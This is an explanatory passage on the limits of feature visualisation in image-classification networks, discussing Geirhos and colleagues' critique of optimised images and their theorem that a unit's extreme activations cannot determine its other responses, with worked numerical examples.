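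Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images don't explain how the network processes photographs. They accept that a good optimised image could differ from photographs in low-level features such as colour and fine texture, but argue that it should resemble them in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. This is a strong argument against treating the optimised image for a class as a guide to every step the network takes to reach its answer.

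It is weaker evidence about whether the picture shows what the output unit responds to. The network may reach a high score for "cat" in more than one way, and the optimised image may show one that rarely occurs in photographs. The image would then show something true about the unit but be of little help in predicting its response to photographs. $S = 1$ is also hard to reach, because photographs of the same class share backgrounds as well as objects. A picture that showed only what matters to the unit would leave out backgrounds such as grass or a sofa, which would lower $S$ even if nothing important was missing.

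Some agreement near the output is expected, because optimisation drives the activations towards a high score for the class. The rise in the last third therefore doesn't prove that the optimised images and photographs follow the same path there. Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, so a method that passes it could still be unreliable. They tested output units because the intended class is known. For hidden units, one would first need to decide which photographs to compare with.

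They recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples. They also warn that someone who controls the model can manipulate both kinds of image, so even using them together may be unreliable in an audit of someone else's network.

### What a unit's extremes leave open

Suppose a researcher knew exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and the activation each produces. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well this information determines the unit's response to any other image. They described an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and a unit as a function $f$ of that list.

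Without any further knowledge, one can always predict the activation halfway between the minimum and the maximum. This prediction is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that nothing better is possible in general. For any rule that turns the four facts into predictions, and any unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same extremes for which

$$\max_x \lvert f'(x) - \text{prediction}(x) \rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

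This remains true if we know that $f$ is a neural network, or that it never decreases when a pixel gets brighter.

An example with one variable shows why. Let $x$ be the contrast of some pattern, from 0 to 1, and consider two units whose activation is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. The first unit's activation rises slowly to 0.01 at $x = 0.9$, then steeply to 1. The second unit's activation rises steeply to 0.99 at $x = 0.1$, then slowly to 1.

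| Contrast of the pattern | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.99 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 1 |

The two units have identical extreme images and activations, but one responds only when the pattern is almost at full contrast, while the other responds strongly to a faint trace of it. We can't even tell from the extremes whether a unit's activation at half contrast is nearer its minimum or its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this simpler question is also unanswerable in general.

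The problem remains even for very simple units once an image has more than one pixel. Suppose one unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both units output their minimum, 0, when both pixels are black and their maximum, 1, when both are white. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

This second example depends on limiting each pixel separately. If we instead limit the norm of the whole image, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image for such a unit is its filter, rescaled. This image shows the relative sizes of the weights, so if we know the unit is a weighted sum, the image and the two extreme activations are enough to predict every response. This doesn't work for deeper units, because they aren't weighted sums of pixels.

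Knowing a limit on how quickly the activation can change also helps. If the activation in the first example could rise by at most 1.2 per unit of contrast, it would have to be at least 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 at $x = 0.9$, which is clearly nearer the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues found that only a small limit of this kind makes the simpler question answerable.

The theorem concerns what the extremes can guarantee, so it doesn't show that real units behave as awkwardly as the two in the table, or that people can't learn from optimised images. The error in the formula is the largest over all possible images, and may come from an image that no camera would ever take. The participants' 82% accuracy with optimised images is consistent with the theorem, because their test photographs came from the two ends of the ranking. Accuracy fell towards chance with less extreme test images, for which the theorem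 provides no guarantee.

The same argument applies to dataset examples if a researcher looks only at the top and bottom of the ranking. But a researcher can also take a random sample of photographs from the dataset and look at their activations. If none of 300 random photographs activates a unit above half its maximum, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of photographs from the same source do. This holds however complicated the unit is.
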